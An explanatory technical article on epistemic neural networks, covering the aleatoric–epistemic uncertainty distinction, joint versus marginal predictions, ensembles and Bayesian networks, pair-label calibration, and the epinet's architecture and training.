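# Epistemic neural networks: measuring uncertainty about the environment and adapting to it at deployment

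## Two kinds of uncertainty

An epistemic neural network (ENN) is a neural network whose output shows how much of its uncertainty could go away with more data. It takes a random input, called the epistemic index, in addition to its usual input. *Epistemic Neural Networks* (Osband, Wen and colleagues, 2021) introduced ENNs as a general form for networks that predict several outcomes together. ENNs are mainly used in agents, which are systems that choose actions. An agent can respond to unfamiliar surroundings by gathering experience, slowing down or asking for help, but only if it has some signal that they are unfamiliar. The design relies on a distinction, much older than machine learning, between uncertainty due to chance and uncertainty due to ignorance.

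Osband and colleagues illustrate the distinction with a drawing that may be a rabbit or a duck. Suppose a network has learned to predict which of the two words a random person would choose, and for one drawing it outputs a probability of 0.5 for each. It could produce this output for two different reasons. People may be evenly split over the drawing, in which case 0.5 is correct and will stay correct with more labels. Or everyone may agree about the drawing, but the network has had too little training data to learn which word they choose.

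The cases come apart when the network has to predict the labels that two people will give to the same drawing. If the drawing is ambiguous, the two labels are independent and each combination has probability 0.5 × 0.5:

| Ambiguous drawing | Second label: rabbit | Second label: duck |
|---|---|---|
| First label: rabbit | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| First label: duck | 0.25 | 0.25 |

If the network merely lacks data, the two people will agree, and only the word they agree on is in doubt:

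| Too little data | Second label: rabbit | Second label: duck |
|---|---|---|
| First label: rabbit | 0.5 | 0 |
| First label: duck | 0 | 0.5 |

Every row and column in both tables adds up to 0.5, so both tables give the same prediction about any one person. If the first person says "rabbit", the probability that the second does too is, by Bayes' rule, the rabbit–rabbit cell divided by its row total. In the first table this is 0.25 / 0.5 = 0.5, so the first label gives the network no information about the second label. In the second table it is 0.5 / 0.5 = 1, so the first label determines the second label.

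A probability distribution over the label of one input is a marginal prediction. A distribution over the labels of several inputs together is a joint prediction. A conventional network outputs only marginal predictions, and the obvious way to get a joint prediction from them is to multiply:

$$P(y_1,\dots,y_\tau)=\prod_{t=1}^{\tau}P(y_t)$$

Multiplication treats the labels as independent, so it always yields the first table, even when the second is the right one.

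Most real cases lie in between. *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (Hüllermeier and Waegeman, 2019) compares a coin known to be fair with a coin of unknown bias, where every bias from 0 to 1 is equally likely. Both have a 1/2 probability of heads on the next toss. For two tosses of the unknown coin, averaging over the biases gives a probability of 1/3 to two heads, 1/3 to two tails and 1/6 to each mixed result. After one head, the unknown coin's probability of another rises from 1/2 to 2/3, and after ten heads in a row it is 11/12, while the fair coin's stays at 1/2.

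Aleatoric uncertainty, named from the Latin word for dice, comes from chance or ambiguity, as in the toss of a fair coin, and more data of the same kind would not reduce it. Epistemic uncertainty comes from a lack of knowledge, so more data could reduce it. Hüllermeier and Waegeman compare the coin toss with asking whether the Swahili word "kichwa" means head or tail. Someone who knows no Swahili may be just as unsure about the word as about the coin, but can look the word up in a dictionary.

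Machine-learning researchers usually put numbers on the two parts with entropy, a measure of how spread out a distribution is. If θ stands for whatever is unknown about the process (the bias of the coin, or the parameters of a network), then

$$\underbrace{H[p(y)]}_{\text{total}}=\underbrace{\mathbb{E}_\theta\,H[p(y\mid\theta)]}_{\text{aleatoric}}+\underbrace{I(y;\theta)}_{\text{epistemic}}$$

The aleatoric term is the entropy that would remain, on average, after learning θ. The last term, the mutual information, is the average amount of entropy that learning θ would remove. In both rabbit–duck tables, a single label has 1 bit of total uncertainty, which is all aleatoric in the first table and all epistemic in the second. For the coin of unknown bias, the uncertainty is about 0.72 bits aleatoric and 0.28 bits epistemic.

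A common way to estimate epistemic uncertainty is to train several networks, called particles, separately on the same task and measure how much they disagree. Together the particles form an ensemble. If every particle assigns the drawing a probability of 0.5 for "rabbit" and 0.5 for "duck", the ensemble reproduces the first table. If half of them output "rabbit" with certainty and the other half "duck", averaging their joint predictions gives the second table.

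All of these calculations assume that new inputs come from the same source as the training data. Distribution shift, a difference between the data or environments met in training and those met in use, can make both the prediction and the uncertainty estimate unreliable. Hüllermeier and Waegeman illustrate this with the coin again. A confidence interval around the coin's bias narrows as tosses accumulate, but if someone then swaps the coin for another, the interval still describes the old coin and may not contain the new one's bias.

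### What an agent can be uncertain about

An agent's environment is everything it acts in and does not control, and the state is the situation at a given moment. The agent receives an observation, which may show only part of the state. It chooses an action, and the environment returns a reward (a number that scores the result) and moves to a new state. The agent's policy is its rule for choosing actions based on what it observes. Charpentier, Senanayake and colleagues (2022) use the standard formal description in *Disentangling Epistemic and Aleatoric Uncertainty in Reinforcement Learning*. The reward function r(s, a) gives the reward for action a in state s, and the transition probability T(s′ | s, a) is the chance that s′ comes next.

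A value function measures how good a situation is in the long run. One common form, the Q-value, is the total reward to expect from taking action a in state s and following policy π afterwards:

$$Q^{\pi}(s,a)=r(s,a)+\gamma\,\mathbb{E}\big[Q^{\pi}(s',a')\big]$$

Here a′ is the action the policy chooses in the next state, and γ, usually a little below 1, makes later rewards count for less.

Uncertainty about the environment is uncertainty about r and T, which describe how actions lead to rewards and new states. An agent can know both perfectly and still be unable to predict what happens next. A robot that has crossed a wet floor a thousand times, and slipped on one crossing in five, cannot predict the next slip, but it has little left to learn about the floor. A robot that has never crossed the floor still has much to learn about it, even if its best guess is also one in five. Simeone (2026)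 makes the same distinction in *Decision Making Needs Uncertainty Quantification*, where only aleatoric uncertainty remains in a known environment, and epistemic uncertainty enters when the agent has to infer the environment from limited data.

The two kinds of uncertainty can call for different actions even when they give the same marginal prediction for the first attempt. Suppose a delivery robot has to make 100 trips. A detour always works and earns 0.6 per trip. A short corridor earns 1 if it is open and 0 if it is blocked, and the robot gives each a probability of one half on the first trip. If the corridor is open or blocked at random on each trip, trying it earns 0.5 on average, so the robot should always take the detour, for a total of 60. If the corridor is instead permanently open or permanently blocked, the robot should try it on the first trip to find out which. With probability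 one half it is open and the robot earns 100 in total. Otherwise the robot earns nothing on the first trip and 59.4 from taking the detour on the other 99, so its expected total is 79.7.

If the robot has only one trip to make, it should take the detour in both cases. Hüllermeier and Waegeman report a common Bayesian argument for ignoring the distinction: an agent that must decide now may not need to know the source of its uncertainty. This argument is sound for that situation, but it doesn't apply when the agent can wait, refuse, or act to gather information.

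### The dispute over the distinction

Anyone who knew the full physical state of a tossed coin could predict the face better than chance, even though a coin toss is the textbook example of randomness. Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues (2025), in *Extending Epistemic Uncertainty Beyond Parameters Would Assist in Designing Reliable LLMs*, conclude that the uncertainty in that case changes from aleatoric to epistemic. *Uncertainty in Physics and AI* (2026) similarly describes a die as random only relative to a model too coarse to track its motion, but adds that some randomness in fundamental physics is part of the theory itself.

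Extra inputs can have the same effect as extra physics. In an example from Hüllermeier and Waegeman, two classes overlap when the learner has one feature of each item but separate cleanly when it has two. The second feature removes the aleatoric uncertainty but increases the epistemic uncertainty, because the richer model needs more data to fit. Similarly, if the network also receives an input that identifies the person looking at the rabbit–duck drawing, an even split may turn out to be two groups of people, each perfectly predictable.

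Der Kiureghian and Ditlevsen (2009), in *Aleatory or epistemic?*, made the general point for structural engineers. They call an uncertainty epistemic if the modeller sees a possibility of reducing it, by gathering data or refining the model, and aleatory if the modeller sees none. The same uncertainty can therefore be epistemic in one model and aleatory in another. They still thought the distinction useful, because within a given model it shows which uncertainties further work might reduce. They also warned that epistemic uncertainty can make events depend on one another, and that an analyst who mistakes it for aleatory uncertainty may miss the dependence. For example, if nobody knows the strength of a batch of steel, the beams cut from it will tend to hold or fail together, as in the second rabbit–duck table.

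A more radical position holds that all uncertainty comes from lack of knowledge. Guidance on earthquake hazards, quoted in a review from the National Academies Press, attributes this view to Bruno de Finetti among others. Accepting it changes less than one might expect, because someone who holds it still has to fill in the joint table, and 0.25 in every cell is a different prediction from 0.5 in each diagonal cell.

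The objection from Bickford Smith and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty*, is harder to dismiss because it concerns how researchers use the two words. They find "aleatoric" used for the spread of the training data, the spread of the test data and the entropy a model would still have after unlimited training, which in general are different quantities. "Epistemic" has definitions based on information, on variance and on distance from the training data. Some of these definitions give opposite answers. *Reexamining the Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty Dichotomy*, by Michael Kirchhof and colleagues in ICLR Blogposts, describes a learner that has narrowed the possible probabilities to exactly 0 and exactly 1, as in the second rabbit–duck table. Its epistemic uncertainty is at its maximum if the term means disagreement among the remaining models, but close to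 zero if it means how many models remain.

Bickford Smith and colleagues would replace both terms. They start from a decision and a loss function, which scores how badly each action turns out. They define uncertainty as the loss an agent expects from the action it thinks best. This is variance when the loss is squared error and entropy when the loss is logarithmic. The reducible part is how much further data would lower that expected loss on average. Calculating it requires specifying the learning method and the policy for acquiring the data.

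That last requirement also answers most of the relativity objection. The robot outside the corridor needs to determine whether observations it could actually make would change its predictions enough to change its route, not whether its uncertainty is aleatoric in some absolute sense. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues likewise define epistemic uncertainty as uncertainty reducible by experiment, and accept that the boundary depends on the apparatus available. For example, a chatbot's uncertainty about an ambiguous request is reducible only if it can ask the user a follow-up question. Whether uncertainty counts as reducible therefore depends on the data the agent can get, and the decision it informs is relative to the agent too.

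The phrase still needs care, because "data" can mean more samples from the same source or samples from a new one. Young (2026), in *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind*, constructs a case with two places to sample. All the training data come from the first, where labels are fair coin flips. At the second, the label equals a hidden bit that never affects the first. No amount of training data reduces the uncertainty about the second place below one bit, but a single observation there removes it. Similarly, the robot that always takes the detour won't learn whether the corridor is open, even after ten thousand trips. Young concludes that more samples can reduce some epistemic uncertainty, but some can be reduced only by changing where the samples come from. The second kind is often more important for an agent, because an agent can collect observations that a fixed dataset lacks.

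The usual estimates may not measure either kind of uncertainty separately. Kirchhof and colleagues' ICLR Blogposts review cites tests of twelve methods in which the aleatoric and epistemic estimates had rank correlations between 0.8 and 0.999, so inputs that scored high on one usually scored high on the other. Bickford Smith and colleagues found that the mutual-information term could poorly predict how far uncertainty would eventually fall, even in simple models with exact calculations, because a model with little data simulates its future data badly. The term was still better than predictive entropy for choosing which data to collect next, which suggests that a rough estimate can be good enough for that purpose.

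Ensembles can also give wrong estimates of epistemic uncertainty. In a noisy version of the two-place example, Young trained ensembles of eight small networks. The true epistemic uncertainty was 0.368 nats (a unit of entropy, like the bit) throughout, but the ensembles' estimate fell from 0.231 early in training to 0.00035 at the end because every network converged on the same prediction of one half. The example is artificial and applies to networks whose training objective has a single best answer. For linear models with many solutions that fit the data equally well, Young shows that the disagreement within an ensemble depends on the spread of the random starting weights. The disagreement matches the true uncertainty only if that spread equals the spread of the answers that were plausible before any data came in.

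## How an epistemic neural network represents what it does not know

A conventional network computes a function f_θ(x), which always returns the same output for a given input x and trained weights θ. In a classifier, this output is one number per class, and the softmax function converts these numbers into probabilities. An ENN instead computes f_θ(x, z), where z is called the epistemic index. Osband and colleagues define an ENN as a family of functions f with parameters θ, paired with a reference distribution P_Z from which z is drawn. P_Z is typically a uniform distribution over a finite list or a standard Gaussian over vectors.

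With z held fixed, an ENN is an ordinary network that makes a prediction for every input, so each value of z represents one hypothesis about how labels depend on inputs. Training changes θ so that these hypotheses fit the data. It never changes P_Z, as Guilhoto, Kaushal and Perdikaris (2026) point out in *A Mutual Information Lower Bound for Multimodal Regression Active Learning*. The hypotheses should agree where data are plentiful, so that the output hardly varies with z, but they can still give different predictions where data are scarce.

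Whether variation with z reflects missing knowledge depends on how the designer builds and trains the network. The definition of an ENN does not guarantee it, since a network that ignores z still counts as an ENN, and so does one that uses z to add meaningless noise to its output.

To predict the labels of several inputs together, an ENN averages over the index:

$$P(y_1,\dots,y_\tau)=\int P_Z(dz)\prod_{t=1}^{\tau}\mathrm{softmax}\big(f_\theta(x_t,z)\big)_{y_t}$$

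In practice, a program draws one value of z, uses it for all τ inputs, and multiplies the probabilities of the individual labels. It repeats this for many draws of z and averages the products.

For any single z the labels are independent. They become dependent because they share a z that nobody observes, just as two tosses of the coin of unknown bias share its bias. Drawing a new z for each input would be like switching to another coin between tosses, and would reduce the formula to a product of marginal predictions. For two labels whose probabilities under index z are p₁(z) and p₂(z), the difference is a covariance:

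$$\mathbb{E}_z[p_1p_2]=\mathbb{E}_z[p_1]\,\mathbb{E}_z[p_2]+\mathrm{Cov}_z(p_1,p_2)$$

The product on the right is the conventional network's prediction, and the ENN adds the covariance. An ENN whose prediction switches between "rabbit" and "duck" depending on the sign of z reproduces the second rabbit–duck table. The two inputs can also be different. If the index values that predict that one corridor is open also predict that a neighbouring corridor is open, finding the first one open raises the probability that the second is open.

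### Turning the variation into a score

An agent often needs a single number, an uncertainty score, to compare with a threshold or to rank inputs. Osband, Asghari and colleagues (2022), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models via Epistemic Neural Networks*, use two. If p(c | x, z) is the probability of class c under index z, and p(c | x) is its average over z, the scores are

$$\text{variance}=\sum_c\mathbb{E}_z\big[(p(c\mid x,z)-p(c\mid x))^2\big]$$

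$$\text{mutual information}=H[p(\cdot\mid x)]-\mathbb{E}_z\,H[p(\cdot\mid x,z)]$$

The second is the entropy of the average prediction minus the average entropy of the predictions. It is the epistemic term of the earlier entropy formula, with z in place of θ.

Suppose z has two equally likely values, and the label is whether a corridor is open when the delivery robot arrives:

| P(open), first z | P(open), second z | Average | Mutual information | Variance score | Chance that two labels agree |
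|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 bits | 0 | 0.5 |
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.53 bits | 0.32 | 0.82 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 1 bit | 0.5 | 1 |

In the middle row, the average prediction of 0.5 has an entropy of 1 bit. A prediction of 0.9 or 0.1 has an entropy of 0.47 bits, so 0.47 bits of the uncertainty are aleatoric and the remaining 0.53 are epistemic. Under the first index value, two labels of the same corridor are both "open" with probability 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81 and both "blocked" with probability 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01, so they agree with probability 0.82. The probability of agreement is the same under the second index value.

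Independent labels with the same average probabilities would agree half the time. The excess of 0.32 equals the variance score. In general, the chance of agreement is the sum of the squared average probabilities plus the variance score. Scores that use only the average prediction, such as its entropy or the gap between the two most likely classes, are the same for all three rows.

Both kinds of score can be calculated by applying a function to the average prediction, then subtracting the average of that function over the individual models. The score is the mutual information if the function is entropy, and the variance if the function is the negative of the squared mean. Ma and Lee (2025) show this in *EUBRL*, a reinforcement-learning method that uses a Bayesian model rather than an ENN.

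The two scores can still rank inputs differently. Predictions of 0.4 and 0.6 have a variance score of 0.02, and so do predictions of 0 and 0.2. But mutual information is 0.03 bits for the first pair and 0.11 bits for the second, because entropy changes faster near certainty. *An Isotropic Approach to Efficient Uncertainty Quantification with Gradient Norms* (2026) lists this sensitivity to where the predictions lie as an objection to mutual information, and uses a variance for each label instead.

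Another objection on the same list is that mutual information is not highest under complete ignorance. It is 0.28 bits for the coin whose bias could be anything from 0 to 1, but 1 bit for a coin known to have either two heads or two tails. *An Isotropic Approach* describes the variance as free of this fault too. That is hard to accept if complete ignorance means that every bias is equally likely, because the variance score is then 1/6 for the first coin and 1/2 for the second. Both scores are higher for the second coin because they measure disagreement, and two extreme hypotheses differ more than a spread of moderate ones.

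When outcomes are numerical, variance can also miss disagreement between hypotheses. Suppose one hypothesis predicts that a robot will stop exactly one metre to the left or right of a line, with equal probability, and another predicts a bell curve centred on the line with a standard deviation of one metre. Both have the same mean and variance, so a score based on the variance of the means is zero, although the hypotheses differ about where the robot will stop. Mutual information detects this difference. Guilhoto and colleagues add a second random input to the ENN, called an aleatoric index, to produce the chance variation within each hypothesis, and derive a computable lower bound on the mutual information for ensembles. On three benchmarks in which an algorithm chooses which data to label, this bound matched or beat every alternative they tried, including variance.

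The number of index values also limits the score, because mutual information cannot exceed the entropy of the index. If an ENN has eight equally likely index values, its score is at most 3 bits, even on a task with a thousand classes, where the total uncertainty can reach almost 10 bits. A threshold chosen for a small ensemble may therefore not suit a larger one. *Structural Limits of the Information-Theoretic Uncertainty Decomposition* (2026) analyses how the attainable range depends on the numbers of samples and classes.

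Guilhoto and colleagues prove that the mutual information goes to zero as data accumulate, provided that the model can represent the true process and its parameters converge to the correct values. The second condition can fail, as in the earlier example where all the training data came from the wrong place. Young uses that example to prove that epistemic uncertainty cannot be defined as both the mutual information and the uncertainty that more training data would remove. An observation can also increase the mutual information. For example, if a label and a hidden bit are independent fair coin flips, knowing the bit reveals nothing about the label, so the mutual information between them is zero. If a sensor then reports only whether the two match, knowing the bit would reveal the label, and the mutual information rises to 1 bit.

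### Ensembles and Bayesian neural networks

An ensemble of K separately trained networks is an ENN whose index picks the particle:

$$f_\theta(x,z)=f_{\theta_z}(x),\qquad z\sim\mathrm{Uniform}\{1,\dots,K\}$$

Here θ contains the weights of all K networks. The corridor table could describe an ensemble of two. The drawback of an ensemble is that each new index value needs another full network. A Gaussian index can supply any number of values to a single set of weights. The epinet, a small network added to a conventional one, uses this property.

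As Young's ensembles showed, particles can agree even when there is epistemic uncertainty. *Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models* (2026) calls the uncertainty that shows up as disagreement "visible" and the rest "invisible", and reports that the visible share grows with scale in ensembles of language models. Other ENNs can also miss epistemic uncertainty, because the scores depend only on how the output varies with z.

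A Bayesian neural network (BNN) makes the weights random instead of adding a random input. In its pure form, it starts with a prior distribution over the weights and uses Bayes' rule to update it on the training data, which gives a posterior distribution. Each set of weights drawn from the posterior gives one network, and the spread of these networks' predictions represents epistemic uncertainty. The exact calculation takes far too much computation for large networks, so researchers approximate it. Osband and colleagues use the term broadly, for any base network combined with a distribution over its weights. Their definition includes ensembles and dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network.

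Their Theorem 3 states that for every BNN, there is an ENN with the same base network that gives the same joint predictions for every set of inputs. It also states that some ENNs have no equivalent BNN with the same base network. To prove the first part, they use a mapping that converts Gaussian random numbers into weights with the BNN's distribution. The ENN receives the Gaussian numbers as z, converts them into weights, and runs the base network with those weights.

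One counterexample proves the second half. Let the base network be linear, f_θ(x) = θᵀx, and let the ENN be θᵀx + θ″z, with an extra parameter θ″. At x = 0 the base network outputs 0 for any weights, so any BNN built on it has no uncertainty about the output there. The ENN outputs θ″z, which varies with z.

This result depends on the base network having no constant term. If it had one, a BNN could make that term random and reproduce the example exactly. Any ENN also becomes a BNN of this broad kind if z is counted as a random weight of a larger network. The ENN's advantage is therefore practical, because a designer can leave a large base network unchanged and put all the randomness in a small addition, without having to find a distribution over millions or billions of weights.

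Osband and colleagues also give a reason for caring about functions more than weights. By de Finetti's theorem, data whose order carries no information behave like independent draws given some hidden random object. A BNN takes that object to be the weights, while an ENN takes it to be the function from inputs to labels. Predictions depend only on the function, and many settings of the weights can compute the same function.

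ENNs need not update by Bayes' rule, as Osband and colleagues note in their fine-tuning paper, so the variation with z does not automatically have the meaning of a posterior. A BNN's variation also has that meaning only under certain conditions. Ahdritz, Gollakota and colleagues (2024) observe in *Provable Uncertainty Decomposition via Higher-Order Calibration* that the usual guarantee assumes that the model family contains the true process and that the Bayesian calculation is feasible. In practice, it is often impossible to check the first assumption or to carry out the calculation for a flexible family.

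### Learning from pairs of answers

A network can also learn joint predictions directly, without an index, if the training data contain two independent answers for each input. In *Experts Don't Cheat*, Johnson, Tarlow and colleagues (2024) train a model to predict the first answer from the input, then the second from the input and the first answer. They compare this to letting a student see someone else's answer, which doesn't help a student who already knows all there is to know. If the model's second prediction shifts towards the first answer, the model therefore lacked some knowledge it could have had.

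The size of the shift gives a variance:

$$V(y\mid x)=p(y\mid x)\,\big[p(y\mid y,x)-p(y\mid x)\big]$$

where p(y | y, x) is the probability of y as the second answer when the first was y. With the numbers from the corridor example, this is 0.5 × (0.82 − 0.5) = 0.16, exactly the variance of 0.9 and 0.1 across the two index values. The two methods describe the same dependence, but an ENN gets it from an index and the pair model learns it from repeated labels.

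Johnson and colleagues prove that the learned variance can be interpreted as the variance of the true probabilities among inputs that the model treats alike. A model is calibrated in the ordinary sense if its predicted probability equals the average true probability within each such group of inputs. It is second-order calibrated if its learned variance also equals the variance of the true probabilities within the group. For example, suppose a model predicts a 0.5 probability of heads for every coin. The coins may all be fair, or they may be a mixture of coins biased in opposite directions that the model cannot tell apart. Ordinary calibration allows both, but second-order calibration requires a variance of zero in the first case and a positive variance in the second.

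The main theorem is that a model is second-order calibrated on single answers if and only if it is calibrated in the ordinary sense on pairs. If inputs come from the same source as the training data, the true probability is within 0.1 of the predicted one for at least 95% of the inputs where such a model reports V = 0.0005.

Johnson and colleagues tested the method on CIFAR-10H, a set of small photographs, each labelled by more than 50 people. The table gives the second-order calibration error, which compares the reported variance with the actual squared gap between predicted and true label frequencies. In the harder version, they scrambled the centre of each image and added extra classes.

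| Method | Original images | Harder version |
|---|---|---|
| Epinet | 0.056 | 0.089 |
| Ensemble of 8 networks | 0.039 | 0.134 |
| Pair prediction | 0.018 | 0.022 |
| Pair prediction with SNGP | 0.009 | 0.011 |

SNGP is a network design that approximates a Gaussian process, a standard Bayesian model of functions. On its own, SNGP scored 0.048 and 0.112, so most of the improvement came from the pairs. The epinet and the ensemble both underestimated their uncertainty. On the harder images, the ensemble's squared error nearly tripled, from 0.053 to 0.148, but its estimated variance stayed at 0.014.

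The comparison somewhat favours pair prediction, because the other methods received the two labels as separate examples and could not use the pairing. Johnson and colleagues also tuned every method for likelihood rather than for the quality of its variance. This matters for an epinet because its initial uncertainty is a design choice. Still, a designer with only single labels would have the same difficulty tuning the epinet.

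In an agent task, a model learned to cross a frozen lake by imitating experts who always knew where the unsafe patch was. The model could see the patch in only half of the episodes. When the patch was hidden, a filter based on the model's response to its own proposed path rejected routes that might be unsafe and kept the safe ones.

The method needs more than one answer to the same question. Ahdritz and colleagues make the rabbit–duck point with X-rays that a model cannot tell apart. One doctor's opinion per scan cannot show whether every scan is ambiguous or whether half clearly need a cast and half clearly do not. A second opinion on each scan can distinguish the two cases.

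Ahdritz and colleagues extend the method from two answers to k. The error in estimating the distribution of true probabilities shrinks like 1/√k, but the amount of data their correction procedure needs grows like the number of classes to the power k. Two answers are enough if the uncertainty measure is based on squared error. Some outcomes, such as what happens to a particular patient, occur only once, so a second answer can't be collected.

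In *Do You Understand Epistemic Uncertainty?*, Foglia, Bobbia and colleagues (2025) extend pair prediction to numerical outcomes, where the covariance between the two predicted answers measures epistemic uncertainty. They prove that copying a single answer to make a pair does not help, because a model trained on duplicated answers learns a covariance equal to the total uncertainty, and the epistemic part cannot be separated from the rest. Their method suits experiments that scientists can repeat, and they demonstrate it on wind-tunnel measurements.

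Pairs of labels can also be used to correct an existing ENN or ensemble. *The Minimax Rate of Perturbed Second-Order Calibration* (Ciosek, Rafiee and colleagues, 2026) gives a procedure that works with any yes/no predictor that outputs a mean and an epistemic variance. Each label is 0 or 1, so the product of two independent labels for the same input averages to the square of the true probability. The procedure adds a little noise to the predictor's outputs, then fits one curve to the labels and another to the products. Subtracting the square of the first curve from the second gives a corrected variance. The error falls roughly as 1/√n with n double-labelled examples, so halving it takes about four times as many. The paper proves that no method can improve on this rate by more than logarithmic factors.

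*Can we trust our models?* (2026) proposes a weaker check that needs only one label per input. Whenever a model outputs a particular distribution over probabilities, the observed frequency should match that distribution's mean. This catches errors in the mean that cancel out when confident and unconfident predictions are pooled. It does not test the spread. For example, a model could report that every fair coin is equally likely to have a 0.9 or 0.1 chance of heads, and it would pass because the mean is 0.5.

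Separating reducible from irreducible uncertainty may not change many decisions, even when the separation is well calibrated. *Flexible Routing via Uncertainty Decomposition* (Peale, Devic and colleagues, 2026) uses repeated labels to decide when a weaker model should answer, pass the question to a stronger one, or abstain. On synthetic data, separating the two kinds of uncertainty clearly improved the choice between answering and passing the question on. But on CIFAR-10H and two sets of language questions, total and irreducible losses were so closely correlated that ranking by total uncertainty worked almost as well as separating the two kinds, once the weaker model was calibrated.

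## The epinet: architecture and training

The definition of an ENN does not specify how the index enters the network or what makes the output vary with it. Osband and colleagues proposed one option, the epinet. It is a small network that takes the index and some of a base network's internal values, and computes a correction to that network's output.

### A forward pass

The base network, with weights ζ, takes an input x and computes its usual output μ_ζ(x). In a classifier this is one number per class, before the softmax. Some of the hidden values it computes on the way, often the last hidden layer, serve as features φ_ζ(x). The epinet, with weights η, takes these features and an index z, a list of D_Z independent draws from a standard Gaussian. The ENN's output is the sum of the two networks' outputs:

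$$f_\theta(x,z)=\mu_\zeta(x)+\sigma_\eta(\tilde x,z),\qquad \tilde x=\mathrm{sg}[\phi_\zeta(x)]$$

Here θ contains both sets of weights, and sg is the stop-gradient, which matters only in training. The epinet is itself a sum of two networks:

$$\sigma_\eta(\tilde x,z)=\underbrace{\sigma^L_\eta(\tilde x,z)}_{\text{learnable}}+\underbrace{\sigma^P(\tilde x,z)}_{\text{prior network}}$$

The prior network has random weights that never change. The learnable part starts with outputs close to zero, so before training, nearly all of the variation with z comes from the prior network. Training then adjusts the learnable part.

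Osband and colleagues use a simple form for the learnable part:

$$\sigma^L_\eta(\tilde x,z)=\mathrm{mlp}_\eta([\tilde x,z])^{\top}z$$

The MLP (multilayer perceptron) is a network of fully connected layers. It takes the features and the index z, joined into one list, and outputs a table with D_Z rows and one column per class. Multiplying the table by z gives a weighted sum of the rows, which is one number per class. For ImageNet, a set of photographs in 1,000 classes, the index has 30 numbers, so the table has 30,000 entries. With 50 hidden units, the MLP needs about 1.5 million weights to produce the table. ResNet-50, the smallest base network in the ImageNet experiment, has about 25 million weights.

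Suppose the delivery robot's network outputs the log-odds that a corridor is open, and the index has two numbers. For an unfamiliar corridor, the base output is 0, and the learnable and prior parts together give the table (2, −1). To keep the arithmetic short, let the table be the same for every z. The index (0.5, −0.3) adds 1.3 to the log-odds, giving a probability of 0.79, and the index (−1, 0.4) adds −2.4, giving a probability of 0.08. For a familiar corridor with a base output of 3 and the table (0.2, −0.1), the same two indices give probabilities of 0.96 and 0.94.

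Only the epinet depends on z, so a program can run the base network once, store its output and features, and rerun only the epinet for each new z. On ImageNet, Osband and colleagues drew 1,000 index values per image, and the 1,000 epinet passes together took less computation than the single pass through the base network.

Some decisions need hundreds of index values. In *Pretrained Joint Predictions for Scalable Batch Bayesian Optimization of Molecular Designs*, Wang-Henderson, Kaufman and colleagues (2025) use epinets to choose batches of candidate drug molecules for testing. To estimate how good the best molecule in a batch will be, they need a number of samples that grows with the square of the batch size, on the order of 600 for a batch of 25.

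### The stop-gradient and pretrained networks

In training, a program computes the gradient of the loss, the direction in which to change each weight to reduce it. The stop-gradient leaves the features' values alone but treats them as constants in this calculation:

$$\nabla_\theta f_\theta(x,z)=\big[\nabla_\zeta\,\mu_\zeta(x),\ \nabla_\eta\,\sigma_\eta(\tilde x,z)\big]$$

The base weights therefore receive gradients only through the base output, so training does not adjust the features to make them more useful to the epinet. The two networks still affect each other because the loss depends on the sum of their outputs. In experiments, Osband and colleagues found that the stop-gradient more reliably produced models that did well on new data, but they did not derive this result.

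A designer can also train the base network first, freeze it, and then train only the epinet, which makes the stop-gradient unnecessary. For ImageNet, Osband and colleagues trained each ResNet for 90 passes through the data, then trained an epinet on the frozen network for another 9. *E-PINNs* (Nair, Jacob and colleagues, 2025) gives an algorithm with both options for networks that solve differential equations. *TerraBind* (2026), a system that predicts how strongly a molecule binds to a protein, adds an epinet with a 256-number index to a frozen pretrained model. In that setup, the epinet learns the error the frozen model still makes on the training data.

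Freezing the base network limits which inputs the epinet can distinguish. If the base network computes the same features for a flooded corridor as for a dry one, an epinet that takes only those features gives the same output for both, whatever the index. The ImageNet epinet partly avoids this because its prior network includes 30 small convolutional networks that take the image itself as input. The epinet's learnable part still depends on the ResNet's features, so it can cancel the convolutional part of the prior only as far as those features allow.

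### Where the prior network comes from

Osband, Aslanides and Cassirer introduced prior networks before the epinet existed, in *Randomized Prior Functions for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018), because the particles of an ordinary ensemble can agree even where data are missing. For example, if an agent has never received a reward, every particle may learn to predict zero reward everywhere, including in places the agent has never visited.

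Their remedy gives each particle k its own fixed random function p_k. Training adjusts the particle's network f_k so that the sum f_k + p_k fits a noisy copy of the data. With enough capacity and training, the sums roughly agree at the observed inputs. At other inputs, each sum depends on p_k and on how f_k generalises.

For linear models with Gaussian noise, Osband, Aslanides and Cassirer prove that this procedure draws exact samples from the Bayesian posterior, provided the label noise and the random functions have the right distributions. Pulling each particle's weights towards a random starting point works equally well in the linear case. In deep networks the two methods differ, and only the added function scaled to the larger exploration problems that Osband and his colleagues tested. They suggest that a penalty spread over so many weights may have little control over the output, while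 an added function acts on the output directly.

They left open whether a single network could replace the ensemble. An epinet does this by replacing the particle number k with the index z. For the Neural Testbed, a collection of small synthetic classification problems, the epinet's prior network combines eight tiny random networks p₁ to p₈, weighted by the eight numbers in the index:

$$\sigma^P(x,z)=\alpha\sum_{i=1}^{8}z_i\,p_i(x)$$

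The factor α is the prior scale. Because the z_i are independent with variance 1, the covariance between the prior network's outputs at two inputs is

$$\mathrm{Cov}_z\big[\sigma^P(x,z),\sigma^P(x',z)\big]=\alpha^2\sum_{i=1}^{8}p_i(x)\,p_i(x')$$

When x′ = x, this expression is the variance of the prediction at that input before training. When the inputs differ, it measures how strongly their predictions rise and fall together. The design of the prior network therefore determines which inputs the untrained ENN treats as related.

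### Training step by step

An epinet needs no special loss. For classification, Osband and colleagues use the ordinary log-loss, averaged over the index, plus weight decay, which penalises large weights:

$$\mathcal L(\theta)=\mathbb E_z\Big[\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}-\ln\mathrm{softmax}\big(f_\theta(x_i,z)\big)_{y_i}\Big]+\lambda\lVert\theta\rVert^2$$

At each training step, the program draws a batch of examples and a few index values (five on ImageNet, eight on the Neural Testbed). It computes the output for every pairing of example and index, averages the losses, adds the penalty, and updates η, as well as ζ unless the base network is frozen. The prior network is used in the forward pass but is never updated. For numerical outputs, squared error replaces the log-loss. *Approximate Thompson Sampling via Epistemic Neural Networks* (2023) trains value functions this way and notes that weight decay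 corresponds to a Gaussian prior over the weights.

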